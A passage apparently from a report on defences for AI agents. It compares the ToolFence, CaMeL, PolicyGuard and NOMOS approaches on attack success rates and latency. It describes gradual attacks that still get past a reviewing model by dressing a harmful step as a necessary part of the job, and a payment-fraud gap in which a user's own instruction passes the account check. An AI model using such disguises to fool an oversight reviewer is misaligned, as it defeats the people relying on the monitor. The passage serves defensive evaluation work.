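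The reviewing model is also a weak point. With ToolFence in place, AgentLAB's gradual attacks against Qwen3-max still succeeded 29.4% of the time, down from 76.3%. An attacker can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model may then approve it.

Fixed checks are usually faster. On a set of AgentDojo tasks, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. Having a model review every important action can also be slow. *PolicyGuard* (2026) measured an average delay of 13.0 to 44.8 seconds per task, depending on the model. *NOMOS* (2026) compared a similar reviewer with rules that a model had translated from a written policy beforehand. Task success did not differ significantly, but the reviewer required 347 model calls while the agents worked, and the fixed rules required none.

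ToolFence checks whether an account number comes from a source the user trusts, so it can miss a fraudulent account that the user supplies. In a separate test of its permissions, all five unauthorised actions that got through came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. If a fraudster persuades the bakeries' manager that the mill has changed banks, the manager's instruction to pay the new account will pass the same check. Calling the mill on a phone number already on file would be a better test.
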